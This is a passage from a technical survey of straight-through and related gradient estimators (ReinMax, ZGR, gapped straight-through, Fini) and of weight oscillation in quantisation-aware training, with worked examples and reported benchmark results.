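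Rounding can also give the straight-through gradient the wrong sign. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) gives an example in which a number θ is rounded to an integer ψ and the goal is to minimise ψ³ − ψ/4. This function increases from each integer to the next, so training should always lower θ. But the slope at ψ = 0 is −0.25, so straight-through raises θ there. At ψ = 1 the slope is 2.75, which pushes θ back down. If θ starts between 0 and 1, it therefore oscillates around the rounding threshold at 0.5 and never reaches the lower values. Such oscillation is a familiar problem in quantised networks.

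### Can the update be useful without being a gradient?

A straight-through update improves the objective if it points within 90 degrees of the true downhill direction and the step is small enough, even if the update is not a gradient. The case for straight-through therefore depends on whether anything ensures that these conditions hold.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Straight-Through Estimator as Projected Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, offer the most ambitious justification. They describe training as a movement of probability distributions in three steps. The first step draws samples from the generator. The second moves each sample slightly down the slope of the loss, which takes it off the hard tokens. The third replaces the generator with the distribution over hard tokens that is nearest to the moved samples in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved,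 on average, to turn one distribution into another. They prove that for small steps this procedure does not increase the expected loss, apart from an error of the order of the squared step size.

That theorem assumes an exact search for the nearest distribution. Cheng and colleagues derive straight-through by replacing the Wasserstein distance with the difference between the two means, which is only a lower bound on it. In the two-token example with p = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the harmless samples move from 0 to 0.09 and the harmful ones from 1 to 0.89, so the mean rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Matching the mean sets p to 0.25, which raises the expected loss. The exact search leaves p at 0.2, because raising it would mean moving extra probability from 0.09 all the way to 1. The exact search therefore avoids raising the loss here only because it leaves p unchanged, and the change in p under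 straight-through comes entirely from the approximation. Cheng and colleagues' remark that the two measures lead to the same minimum for a pair of distributions on 0 and 1 does not apply here, because the moved samples are at 0.09 and 0.89.

The Wasserstein interpretation explains where the update comes from, but the descent guarantee does not extend to straight-through. The experiments in the same paper are a better argument for it. On image models with binary hidden variables, straight-through had test losses of 119.1, 107.6 and 104.2 for three architectures. On all three, it beat the unbiased estimators REBAR and RELAX but lost to ARM, which is also unbiased and had losses of 110.3, 98.2 and 101.3.

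Other evidence in defence of the straight-through estimator is also empirical. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that straight-through gradients worked for fitting simulations of random reactions despite their possible bias. *MuProp* also reports that the estimator works well in practice, but its own method clearly outperformed it on certain tasks.

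The bias sometimes helps. Andriyash and colleagues searched a graph of 1,000 nodes for a large group of nodes that all connect to one another. With one value of a constant in the objective, Gumbel-softmax got stuck in poor solutions, and with another its bias sped up the search. Because changing only that constant made the estimator fail, this accidental benefit is hard to rely on. On some image models, the bias also kept hidden variables from switching off early, though an explicit adjustment to the loss had the same effect.

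*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020), which derives the straight-through estimator for deep networks from a series of linear approximations, gives a more dependable argument. Once a classifier reaches 100% accuracy on its training data, the bias in its gradients no longer matters, because no better optimum exists. The equivalent for safety tuning would be a generator whose sampled text reaches the lowest possible harm score on the training prompts. This argument requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which is usually unknown when the loss includes a KL penalty.

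### When the optimum survives

When generating one token, a score that is linear in the token vector guarantees the right optimum, but a weaker condition is enough. With two possible tokens, the average update weights the slopes at the two tokens by p and 1 − p. If both slopes have the same sign as the true difference, the update has the right sign at every p, however the loss curves between the tokens. In the two-token example, the slope at the harmful token has the right sign, but the slope at the harmless token, −0.9, has the wrong one.

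With a larger vocabulary, one can check whether training would stay at the best token after reaching it. Near that point, almost every sample is the best token, so the derivative vector g at that token determines the update. Straight-through lowers the logit of every other token if the best token has the smallest entry in g. Otherwise, some other token gains probability and the generator drifts away from the best one. The check takes one backward pass, but it requires knowing the best token, and passing it does not ensure that training reaches that token from a distant start.

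The failure to expect depends on whether the loss is convex or concave. A convex loss lies above its tangent lines, so the straight-line guess makes every other token look better than it is. The best token may then be unstable, and training can end in a mixture, as with (z − 0.45)². A concave loss lies below its tangents, so every other token looks worse than it is. This makes the best token stable, but a bad one may be stable too, in which case the result depends on where training starts. With −(z − 0.45)², the average gradient estimate is 0.9 − 2p, so training that starts below p = 0.45 ends at the wrong token. The landmark example is also concave, because maximising a convex function is the same as minimising a concave one. Second-order corrections such as ReinMax reduce both errors.

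Text adds a further condition because an early token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. The average gradient is exact only if the expected score of the finished text, including this influence, is linear in the early token's vector. Even a classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each token does not meet this condition, because the early token influences later ones through the generator's layers and softmax, which are not linear. When Bengio and colleagues named the method, they similarly warned that the gradient is not guaranteed to have the right sign once it passes through further hidden layers.

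## How far do better estimators reduce the bias?

Straight-through uses the slope at the sampled token to guess the score of every other token. Liu and colleagues reduce the error with ReinMax, an estimator that averages the slopes at the two tokens it compares:

f(e_i) − f(e_j) ≈ ½(g_i + g_j) · (e_i − e_j).

ReinMax is based on Heun's method, a second-order technique for solving differential equations numerically. *Beyond ReinMax* explains it more simply. The difference in score between two tokens is the area under the slope as the input moves from one to the other. Straight-through approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at the sampled token, while ReinMax uses a trapezium whose parallel sides are the slopes at the two tokens. The trapezium is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for a quadratic loss.

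In the two-token example, the slopes of −0.9 and 1.1 average to the true gradient of 0.1. ReinMax therefore gives the correct gradient on average at every p, and training moves towards p = 0 from any starting point.

With any other two-token loss, the ReinMax average is still the mean of the two slopes for every p. Training therefore always moves toward a single token rather than a mixture, and that token is the better one if the mean slope has the right sign. The mean slope is about half the true difference for |z − 0.45|^1.5 and about twice the true difference for |z − 0.45|^3, but it has the right sign in both cases.

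### Two slopes from one sample

The generator draws one token, so a backward pass through the classifier yields the slope at that token only. ReinMax weights the slope so that the formula holds on average over many draws. The computation has three steps:

1. Average the generator's probabilities with the hard token it drew.
2. Multiply the classifier's gradient by the softmax derivative at this averaged vector, and double the result.
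3. Subtract half of the plain straight-through update.

In the earlier three-token trace, the probabilities were (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the generator drew the second token, so the averaged vector is (0.33, 0.62, 0.05). With classifier derivatives of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, straight-through gives the logits a gradient of (−0.29, 0.26, 0.02), while ReinMax gives (−0.50, 0.53, −0.04), which changes the sign of the third entry. Liu and colleagues found the extra computing time negligible, and ReinMax needs no second derivatives.

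He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, write the same update in another form. One half of it is half the straight-through update. The other half is

½ [g · (D − π)] (D − π),

where D is the sampled token and π the vector of probabilities. For a softmax, D − π is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits. This half is therefore a score-function update, except that the bracket holds a straight-line guess at how much worse than average the token is, in place of its actual score. It also brings in some of the score-function estimator's noise.

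### The cost in variance

In the two-token example, the ReinMax estimate of the derivative with respect to p is 1.1/(2p) when the generator draws the harmful token and −0.9/(2(1 − p)) when it draws the harmless one. At p = 0.5 these are 1.1 and −0.9, the same as for straight-through. At p = 0.01 they are 55 and about −0.45, so 99% of draws push the generator slightly towards the harmful token and the other 1% push it strongly away.

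| Estimator at p = 0.01 | Average (true gradient 0.1) | Standard deviation | Samples needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.88 | 0.2 | 4 |
| ReinMax | 0.1 | 5.5 | about 3,000 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.1 | 3.0 | about 920 |
| Score-function, average loss as baseline | 0.1 | 1.0 | about 100 |

So when harmful output is already rare, ReinMax can be noisier than the unbiased estimator it is meant to improve on. This depends on the loss. Here the slopes are about ten times as large as the difference in score, and ReinMax would compare better on a loss with gentler slopes.

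Changing the weights cannot help in this case. Suppose an estimator multiplies the slope by w₁ after a harmful draw and by w₀ after a harmless one. The losses z and z² both have a true derivative of 1. The slope of z² is 2 at the harmful token and 0 at the harmless one, so the estimate is exact only if 2p·w₁ = 1. The slope of z is 1 at both tokens, so the estimate is exact only if p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀ = 1. The only weights that satisfy both equations are the ReinMax weights, w₁ = 1/(2p) and w₀ = 1/(2(1 − p)).

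*Beyond ReinMax* measured gradient noise in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a code, in this case a discrete one, and reconstructs them. After 50 epochs of training on MNIST digits, the standard deviation over 1,024 sampled gradients was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through. The paper traced the difference to step 1 of the computation, where the averaged vector changes with every draw. Replacing the sampled token there with the most probable one reduced the standard deviation to 2.873, but added so much bias that the method no longer worked.

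### Generalised straight-through

With a larger vocabulary, many different weightings are exact for quadratic losses, and it makes sense to look for the least noisy one. Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, approach the problem by defining the whole family first. Every member replaces the missing derivative of the sampling step with a substitute matrix, and Hooper and Shekhovtsov require two properties of the resulting estimator:

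- **Linearity.** The estimate for the sum of two losses equals the sum of the estimates for each.
- **Linear unbiasedness.** For any loss that is linear in the token vector, the estimate averages to the true gradient.

The family includes plain straight-through, ReinMax and three other estimators, DARN, FouST and ZGR. Liu and colleagues describe DARN and FouST as straight-through multiplied by 1/(nπ), where n is the number of options and π is the probability of the sampled one. This factor can become very large, such as 200 for a token with a probability of one in ten million in a vocabulary of 50,000. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax at a relaxation temperature of 1 fails the second requirement, because at p = 0.5 its average is a third too small even for a linear loss.

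ZGR is the limit of the Gumbel-Rao estimator as the relaxation temperature approaches zero. Many different noise draws lead to the same token, but straight-through Gumbel-softmax computes its derivative from only one of them. Gumbel-Rao averages the derivative over several noise draws that would all have produced the sampled token. This reduces the variance without changing the mean, though *Beyond ReinMax* reports that Gumbel-Rao takes about three times as long to run as the other methods. ZGR has a closed formula that needs no extra sampling.

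Hooper and Shekhovtsov prove that ZGR and ReinMax are the same estimator. The two estimators had to agree on average, at least for two tokens, because the mean of straight-through Gumbel-softmax tends to the mean of the two slopes as the temperature falls. The proof shows that their individual estimates agree too. ReinMax was derived as a numerical correction to straight-through and ZGR as a limit of Gumbel-softmax, but good results for either support the same method.

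Hooper and Shekhovtsov then search the family for estimators with minimum variance, using a proxy for the variance that they can minimise exactly. They derive two versions, both unbiased on linear losses. The "hard" version is also unbiased on quadratic losses, while the "soft" version only penalises bias on them. As the penalty coefficient grows, the soft version approaches the hard one. When the coefficient is small, the result is close to plain straight-through, so straight-through is a reasonable choice when variance is the main concern.

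In their tests, they report a better trade-off between bias and variance on synthetic problems and better training of variational autoencoders. He and Wu write that the minimum-variance estimator has lower weight variance than ReinMax in theory but does not consistently beat it in practice. It may also be hard to use with a large vocabulary. In He and Wu's version of the formula, the hard estimator requires solving a linear system with as many equations as there are options. A language model with 50,000 tokens would have to solve a system of 50,000 equations at every position in the text, whereas ReinMax needs only a few operations on vectors of that length.

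### Gapped straight-through and the low-variance versions of ReinMax

Fan and colleagues had already used the abbreviation GST for *gapped* straight-through, a single estimator related to Hooper and Shekhovtsov's *generalised* family only in that both derive from the same earlier method. Gapped straight-through replaces Gumbel noise with a procedure that takes less computation. The generator first draws a token from its ordinary probabilities. The method then shifts the logits by a fixed rule so that the drawn token has the highest logit by a clear gap, and differentiates a softmax of the shifted logits.

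The size of the gap comes from the average effect of Gumbel noise. When a token with probability π is drawn, its noisy logit exceeds the next highest by −log(1 − π)/π on average. This gap is about 1.4 for a token with probability 0.5 and approaches 1 for rare tokens. The shift depends only on the drawn token and the logits, so repeated noise draws add no variance. Fan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST autoencoders and the ListOps parsing task, and reported better results than strong baselines on both.

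*Beyond ReinMax* keeps ReinMax and tries to remove the noise from its first term. ReinMax-Rao replaces that term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV uses a control variate, a noisy quantity that tends to rise and fall with the first term. It subtracts this quantity, then adds back an estimate of its average. In theory this leaves the bias unchanged, but in these experiments ReinMax-CV was somewhat more biased than ReinMax. The paper attributes the extra bias to a derivative that the usual Gumbel-Rao code leaves out.

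The paper trained MNIST autoencoders with six code sizes. The test losses for three of them were (lower is better):

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 values each | 8 variables, 64 values each | 30 variables, 10 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 106.03 | 101.74 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.62 | 113.71 | 103.97 |
| Gapped straight-through | 129.15 | 105.34 | 100.77 |
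| ReinMax | 127.27 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

Across all six code sizes, ReinMax improved on plain straight-through by about 10 to 36 points, but on straight-through Gumbel-softmax by only 0.6 to 2.7 points. The better of the two low-variance versions gained at most another 0.7 points, and for one code size neither gained anything. On this task, therefore, most of the improvement comes from switching from plain straight-through to straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

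ReinMax-Rao had the lowest test loss at 16 and 64 values per variable, the two largest sizes in the study. *Beyond ReinMax* takes this as a sign that low variance matters more than low bias when there are many options. Text vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, far more than 64, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the estimator with the lowest bias might not be the best one for text.

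### Beyond second order

A third-order estimator might reduce the bias further. Fini, a method by He and Wu, gives estimators of any chosen order for variables that count things. It multiplies the slope at the sampled value by a weight that makes the estimate unbiased for every polynomial up to degree D. Of the possible weights, it uses the one with the smallest average square, which also has the lowest variance. For a Poisson count z with mean λ, the second-order weight for the derivative with respect to log λ is (z + λ)/2. Treating each count as a separate category and applying ReinMax is also exact to second order, but adds λ²/2 to the variance of the weight.

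He and Wu tested Fini on several models with count variables. On MNIST autoencoders with Poisson codes, the training losses were 118.60 for third-order Fini and 118.88 for second-order Fini. EAT-cubic, a method designed for Poisson variables, reached 120.06, and ReinMax 125.87. On a synthetic model of neural spikes, both versions of Fini tied with EAT-cubic at a loss of about 330.6, ahead of Gumbel-softmax at 331.9 and the score-function estimator at 333.2. ReinMax was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it was designed for unordered categories and had to approximate the counts.

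The tests closest to language use two topic models, which describe documents by their word counts. On the 20 Newsgroups collection, both versions of Fini had a training loss of 179.3 and ReinMax had 191.3. Yet ReinMax predicted held-out words better, with a perplexity of 638 against about 660. This may be because its bias happened to favour that measure, as He and Wu suspect. On the larger RCV1 collection, third-order Fini was slightly ahead, at 379 against 384. None of the tests of ReinMax, the minimum-variance estimators, gapped straight-through or Fini involves a language model generating text, and the models tested are far smaller than language models.

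The third-order version does not carry over to hard tokens, where second order is the limit for estimators built on slopes alone. Let x_i be the entry of the token vector at position i, and compare the losses x_i² and x_i³. Both equal 1 at token i and 0 at every other token, so their true gradients are identical. Their slopes are 2 and 3 at token i, and zero at every other token. Any estimator that is linear in the slopes must therefore return 1.5 times as much for the cube as for the square, so it cannot be correct for both. Count variables avoid this problem because they have more than two values along the same line.

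Other numerical methods have the same problem. *Beyond ReinMax* considers Simpson's rule, which needs the slope halfway between two tokens, where the input is no longer real text. It also considers cubic interpolation, which needs second derivatives of the classifier. Liu and colleagues calculate that a standard fourth-order method would require n² + n slopes, one for each token and each blend of two tokens, or about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000.

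### A saturated classifier

Even an estimator that is exact for quadratics can miss nearly the whole gradient. As an illustration, not a measurement of any real classifier, let the harm score in the two-token problem be

f(z) = sigmoid(20(z − 0.5)).

The harmless token scores 0.00005 and the harmful one 0.99995, as they might under a confident and accurate classifier, so the true difference is about 1.0. But the score rises almost entirely between the two tokens, and its slope at each is only about 0.0009. The straight-through and ReinMax estimates both average 0.0009 at every p, which has the right sign but is about 1,100 times too small.

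An optimiser that rescales its gradients could compensate for the bias if the harm score were the only term in the loss, but it cannot when the loss includes a KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference model at p = 0.5, the true optimum is p ≈ 0.00005. Training with either estimator and the exact gradient of the penalty settles at p ≈ 0.498, which leaves the generator almost as harmful as before.

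He and Wu prove a more extreme version of this. A smooth function can have zero slope at every value a discrete variable takes and still have different heights at those values. Every estimator that only reweights slopes then returns zero, although the true gradient is not zero. Their bound on the bias of a second-order estimator depends on the largest third derivative of the loss, which reaches 1,000 for the sigmoid above, so the bound does not guarantee that the bias is small.

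One remedy is to train on the sigmoid's input, which here is 20(z − 0.5). Because this is linear, straight-through and ReinMax both estimate its gradient without bias. But this changes the objective from the expected harm score to the expected log-odds of harm. Lowering one text's harm score from 1% to 0.01% then counts as much as lowering another's from 50% to about 1%, and the generator can improve its average by further lowering the scores of harmless text.

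## What does estimator bias mean in a quantised network?

For sampled tokens, the definition of bias relies on an average over many random draws. A quantised network, whose weights or activations can take only a small set of values, usually involves no random draws. For example, rounding 0.43 to the nearest integer always gives 0. The straight-through estimator is the most common way to train such networks, and researchers disagree about whether to call its errors there "bias".

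### Rounding and latent weights

Quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with numbers of eight bits or fewer, which saves memory and power when the network runs. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, write the rounding of a weight w as

q(w) = s · clip(round(w/s), n, p),

where s is the distance between neighbouring values, and n and p are the lowest and highest integers that the format can hold. With s = 0.1 and integers from −4 to 3, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A weight of 0.9 is out of range and becomes 0.3.

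Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network. It costs little accuracy at eight bits but often a lot at four or fewer. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding in the training loop, so that the network can adapt to it. Each step works as follows:

1. Round every stored full-precision weight w to q(w).
2. Run the network with the rounded weights and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to find the derivative of the loss with respect to q(w).
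4. Multiply this derivative by the learning rate and subtract the result from w, as if rounding had a derivative of 1. For a weight outside the range, use a derivative of 0.

The stored number w is called a latent weight, and the finished network contains only q(w). *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) explains that latent weights allow small updates to accumulate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a derivative of 0.5 moves a weight by 0.0005. If training kept only the rounded weight, the next rounding would erase this change. When s is 0.1, a hundred such steps in the same direction move a latent weight by 0.05, from one of the allowed values to the rounding threshold.

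### A weight that never settles

Suppose a latent weight w is rounded to q, which is 0 when w is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is (q − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 at q = 0 and 0.36 at q = 1, so 0 is the better value. The slope of the loss is −0.8 at q = 0 and 1.2 at q = 1. The straight-through update therefore raises w when q = 0, even though that is the better value, and lowers w when q = 1.

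With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at w = 0.31, the latent weight moves to 0.39, 0.47, 0.55, 0.43 and 0.51, then returns to 0.39 and repeats the cycle. The rounded values are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the network uses the worse value, 1, in two steps out of five.

The share of steps spent at q = 1, a, does not depend on the learning rate. For w to stay near 0.5, the upward and downward moves must cancel, which means 1.2a = 0.8(1 − a), so a = 0.4. Nagel and colleagues found the same in a regression with one weight, where a smaller learning rate made the swings smaller but not less frequent. A run that stops at an arbitrary step has a 40% chance of ending on the worse value.

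The average loss over the cycle is 0.24, compared with 0.16 if the weight stayed at 0. The average value of q equals the target, 0.4, which the format cannot represent, much as the generator in the two-token problem settled on a mixture of tokens. But the finished network has to use a single value. The loss increases by a larger factor when the target is close to an allowed value. With a target of 0.1, the weight spends a tenth of its time at 1, and the average loss is 0.09, nine times the loss at 0.

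### Bias relative to what?

When Bengio and colleagues called the straight-through estimator biased, they were describing a unit with a random output. Nagel and colleagues object that later authors repeated the claim for quantisation-aware training, and called the bias a fundamental drawback, without defining it. Ordinary rounding has no probability distribution to average over. (Stochastic rounding, which would round 0.43 up to 1 with a probability of 0.43, is an exception.)

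Nagel and colleagues accept that the gradients are in some sense wrong for the latent weights, but consider this irrelevant because the forward pass never uses those weights. Following Helwegen and colleagues, they see a latent weight as a reservoir that collects small updates, and they call the comparison with a full-precision gradient misleading.

Other researchers treat the error as a basic defect. *StableQAT* (2026) argues that the gap between the true derivative of rounding and its substitute makes updates biased and unstable and worsens final performance, especially at very low bit widths. Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, likewise attributes noisy updates and oscillations to a mismatch between surrogate gradients and the quantised objective.

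*QUASAR* (2026) makes the complaint precise by defining gradient mismatch as the gradient at the rounded weights minus the gradient at the latent weights. At w = 0.47 in the example, the two gradients are −0.8 and 0.14, so the mismatch is −0.94. The mismatch is harmful here because the gradient at the latent weight, 2(w − 0.4), would take w to 0.4, which rounds to the better value.

The same mismatch can also help, according to Li, Ma and Cui (2026) in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*. They describe the loss around a trained network as a nearly flat basin with steep walls. For example, suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is zero when |q| is at most 0.6 and 5(|q| − 0.6)² beyond that. If full-precision training reaches w = 0.55, the gradient is zero there, so further full-precision training changes nothing. Rounding then gives q = 1, with a loss of 0.8, although q = 0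 would have no loss.

Straight-through training uses the slope at q = 1, which is 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, it lowers w to 0.51 and then to 0.47, which rounds to q = 0. The slope at q = 0 is zero, so w stays at 0.47.

In these two examples, the outcome of training depends on whether the slope at each rounded value points towards a better one. The slope for (q − 0.4)² points from 0 towards a worse value, 1, while the slope in the basin points from 1 towards a better value, 0. The size of the mismatch therefore does not show whether training will succeed.

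Li and colleagues prove that straight-through training brings the rounded weights back into the basin within a bounded number of steps if the rounding error is small relative to the basin's width and its walls are steep enough. Fewer bits mean larger rounding errors, so the bound grows, and eventually the guarantee no longer applies.

Their experiments fit this account. On image classifiers, extra full-precision training followed by rounding did not match an equal amount of quantisation-aware training, and the gap was widest at low bit widths. In a 213-million-parameter language model with weights rounded to four bits, quantisation-aware training moved the weights a much shorter distance than GPTQ, a post-training method, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. That experiment used a single random seed, and the plots of the loss surface cover only one or two directions out of millions.

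### Coarse gradients

Rounding a network's activations is deterministic, but the data can supply the randomness needed to define an estimator's bias. A network with on-off activations has a zero gradient on almost every training example. Its average loss over all possible inputs can still be smooth, because a small change in the weights flips the activations for a small share of the inputs. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) compares the average surrogate gradient with the true gradient of this average loss.

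Their model has two layers, with weights in full precision. Each input consists of m vectors Z₁ to Z_m, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first layer multiplies each vector by the same weights w and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds these outputs with weights v₁ to v_m:

y = Σ v_i · 1[Z_i · w > 0].

A network of the same form with true weights v* and w* supplies the correct answers, and the loss is half the squared error. Since the length of w does not affect the output, the average loss depends on w only through the angle between w and w*.

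Yin and colleagues call the surrogate gradient a coarse gradient. They compare three substitutes for the derivative of the on-off step:

- **Identity:** the derivative is 1 everywhere.
- **ReLU:** the derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.
- **Clipped ReLU:** the derivative is 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

For ReLU and clipped ReLU, the average coarse gradient provably never points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. If the learning rate is small enough and w does not shrink towards zero, the average loss falls at every step, and training converges to a saddle point or a minimum, which may be only local. The proof assumes unlimited data.

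The identity also satisfies the 90-degree condition, but it fails because of the length of its gradient. A step of size η along a coarse gradient g changes the loss by at most

−η (g · ∇f) + ½ L η² |g|²,

where ∇f is the true gradient and L limits how quickly it changes. The loss is certain to fall only if the first term outweighs the second. The model can have a spurious local minimum, where w points in exactly the opposite direction to w*. Near that point, the first term shrinks to zero, but the identity's coarse gradient does not. No fixed learning rate is then small enough to guarantee a decrease. With m = 2 and v* = (1, 0), for example, the spurious minimum has v = (−1/3, 2/3). The average coarse gradient there is exactly zero with ReLU, but has a length of about 0.089 with the identity.

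Leaving a spurious minimum is not harmful in itself, and under Yin and colleagues' formula the identity's average coarse gradient vanishes at the true weights. The evidence of harm comes from their experiments. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, with 4-bit activations using the other two substitutes, then continued from those good solutions with the identity. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs. After another 200 epochs at normal learning rates, the solution was much worse.

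Their validation accuracies on CIFAR-10 photographs, with rounded activations and full-precision weights, were:

| Substitute derivative | VGG-11, 2 bits | ResNet-20, 2 bits | ResNet-20, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 86.58% | 46.52% | 54.16% |
| ReLU | 88.69% | 48.05% | 86.59% |
| Clipped ReLU | 90.92% | 88.39% | 91.24% |

ReLU did almost as badly as the identity on ResNet-20 at two bits, so the guarantee for two layers does not carry over to deeper networks. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good substitute should match the rounded activation at its extremes. Clipped ReLU does this because it is flat where the activation has reached its maximum. The usual rule for weights, which sets the derivative to 0 outside the range, has the same shape.

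### Predictions for large models

Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, analyse linear regression with rounded weights and rounded inputs, in the limit of infinitely many weights. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed, that training uses each example only once, and that the part of the weight vector unrelated to the true weights behaves like Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, training follows a deterministic differential equation for two quantities, the size of the latent weights and their alignment with the true weights.

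The equation predicts that the test error stays on a plateau, drops sharply and then levels off. The timing depends on the range of values the weights can take, and too narrow a range slows training and raises the final error. Rounding the inputs has the same effects, and with 3-bit inputs the error can rise and fall before it settles. For some input ranges, however, training stays stable at higher learning rates than it would without rounding. Simulations with a few hundred weights closely matched the predicted learning curves.

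With a small learning rate, rounding the weights adds

σ² Δ² p(1 − p)

to the final error. Here Δ is the distance between neighbouring values and σ² is the average square of a rounded input. The number p locates the ideal weight between its two neighbours, from 0 at the lower one to 1 at the upper one. Setting σ² = 1, Δ = 1 and p = 0.4 gives 0.24, the average loss of the oscillating weight in the example. A smaller learning rate cannot remove this error, but an extra bit roughly halves Δ, which cuts the error to about a quarter for the same p.

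### When does training converge?

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) studies straight-through training with a limited number of examples. Its two-layer network has binary activations and binary first-layer weights, and the correct answers come from a network with true binary weights. For n weights and normally distributed inputs, the paper proves that on the order of n² examples are enough for the weights, averaged over training, to converge to the true weights. With on the order of n⁴ examples, the weights reach the true values without averaging. If the answers contain noise, the weights repeatedly leave the optimum and return to it, so the result depends on when training stops. In the paper's experiments, straight-through training failed on inputs that were not normally distributed, but normalisation made it effective again.

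Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, finds a case where the straight-through update is an exact subgradient of a loss other than the training loss. A subgradient extends the idea of a gradient to convex functions with corners. The network has on-off activations and a fixed second layer, its first-layer weights start at zero, and training uses the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification. Training with the identity derivative then makes exactly the same updates as subgradient descent on the convex loss max(0, −y u·x), where x is the input, y = ±1 is its class and the vector u summarises the first-layer weights.

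This convex loss is also zero at u = 0, whatever the data, so a low value does not guarantee correct classification. Ying's second result is more informative. If a margin γ separates the two classes and no input is longer than R, the weights from a randomly chosen step of one pass over n examples have an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n). This bound does not contradict the identity's failure in Yin and colleagues' model, where training changes both layers.

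Guarantees for more general networks are weaker. *Q-MINO*, which combines several recent gradients into a steadier update, is proved to converge only to the neighbourhood of a solution. The bound in *QUASAR* adds a term for rounding error to the usual terms for the starting point and the noise in the data, and the method is designed to reduce the rounding term. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable for the plain update, because the latent weight in the worked example never converges even though its loss is a simple quadratic. Ying also cites a convex problem, constructed by Bai, Wang and Liberty, on which a well-known method for training binary weights fails to converge.

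### Oscillations in real networks

Nagel and colleagues count an oscillation whenever a rounded weight moves in the opposite direction to its previous change. They trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on the ImageNet collection with 3-bit weights. By their threshold, 4.9% of the weights were still oscillating at the end of training.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the batch normalisation layers. These keep running averages of the mean and variance of their inputs for use after training, and sudden jumps in the rounded weights make the averages inaccurate. Recomputing them after training raised accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50%. The gain was only 0.1 points with 8-bit weights. It was also below 0.1 points on ResNet-18, where each output sums over more weights and the jumps tend to cancel. Language models normally use normalisation layers without running averages, so they should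 not lose accuracy in this way.

Oscillation also left some weights on the wrong value. When Nagel and colleagues searched for the best combination of values for the oscillating weights, the training loss fell from 1.357 to 1.307 and accuracy rose to 70.12%. They also chose between each weight's two values at random, in proportion to the time it had spent at each. This gave about the same average loss as the final weights from training, so the final value of an oscillating weight seems to be largely due to chance.

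The first of two proposed remedies is dampening, which adds a penalty λ(w − q)² that pulls each latent weight towards its current rounded value. In the worked example, the weight still oscillates if λ is below 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1.2, it settles on the better value, 0. Above 1.2, it can get stuck at either value. Too much dampening also reduced accuracy in MobileNetV2, where increasing λ gradually during training gave the best accuracy, 70.37%.

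The other remedy, freezing, fixes a weight at its more frequent value once it oscillates too often. It reached 70.33% and added almost no computing time, whereas dampening lengthened training by about a third. Methods that only multiply the surrogate gradient by a positive number cannot stop the oscillation in the one-weight example, because they never change the direction of the update.

With both weights and activations at three bits, the accuracies on ImageNet were:

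| Network | Full precision | Standard method | Dampening | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 65.1% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| EfficientNet-lite | 75.4% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 71.0% |

The results for the standard method on the two MobileNets come from another group's paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. Nagel and colleagues ran the standard method themselves on EfficientNet-lite, and the gain there was smaller. On MobileNetV2 at four bits, a method that only rescales the gradient reached 70.3%, close to the 70.5% for dampening and 70.6% for freezing. However, the rescaling method started from a slightly better full-precision model.

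Early in training, large updates cause many useful changes in weight values, and simply counting changes would include these as oscillation. *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025) therefore divides the distance travelled by the rounded weight by the distance travelled by the latent weight. The ratio is about 1 for a weight that moves steadily through many values. In the worked example, it is about 8 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 80 with a learning rate of 0.01. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) uses the same ratio when training language models in a 4-bit format. To save memory, it tracks only the 5% of weights closest to a rounding threshold.

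Along with oscillation, slow convergence can be a problem at very low bit widths. *WinQ* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters converged much more slowly with one or two bits than with four, and links the slowdown to flat regions of the loss surface.

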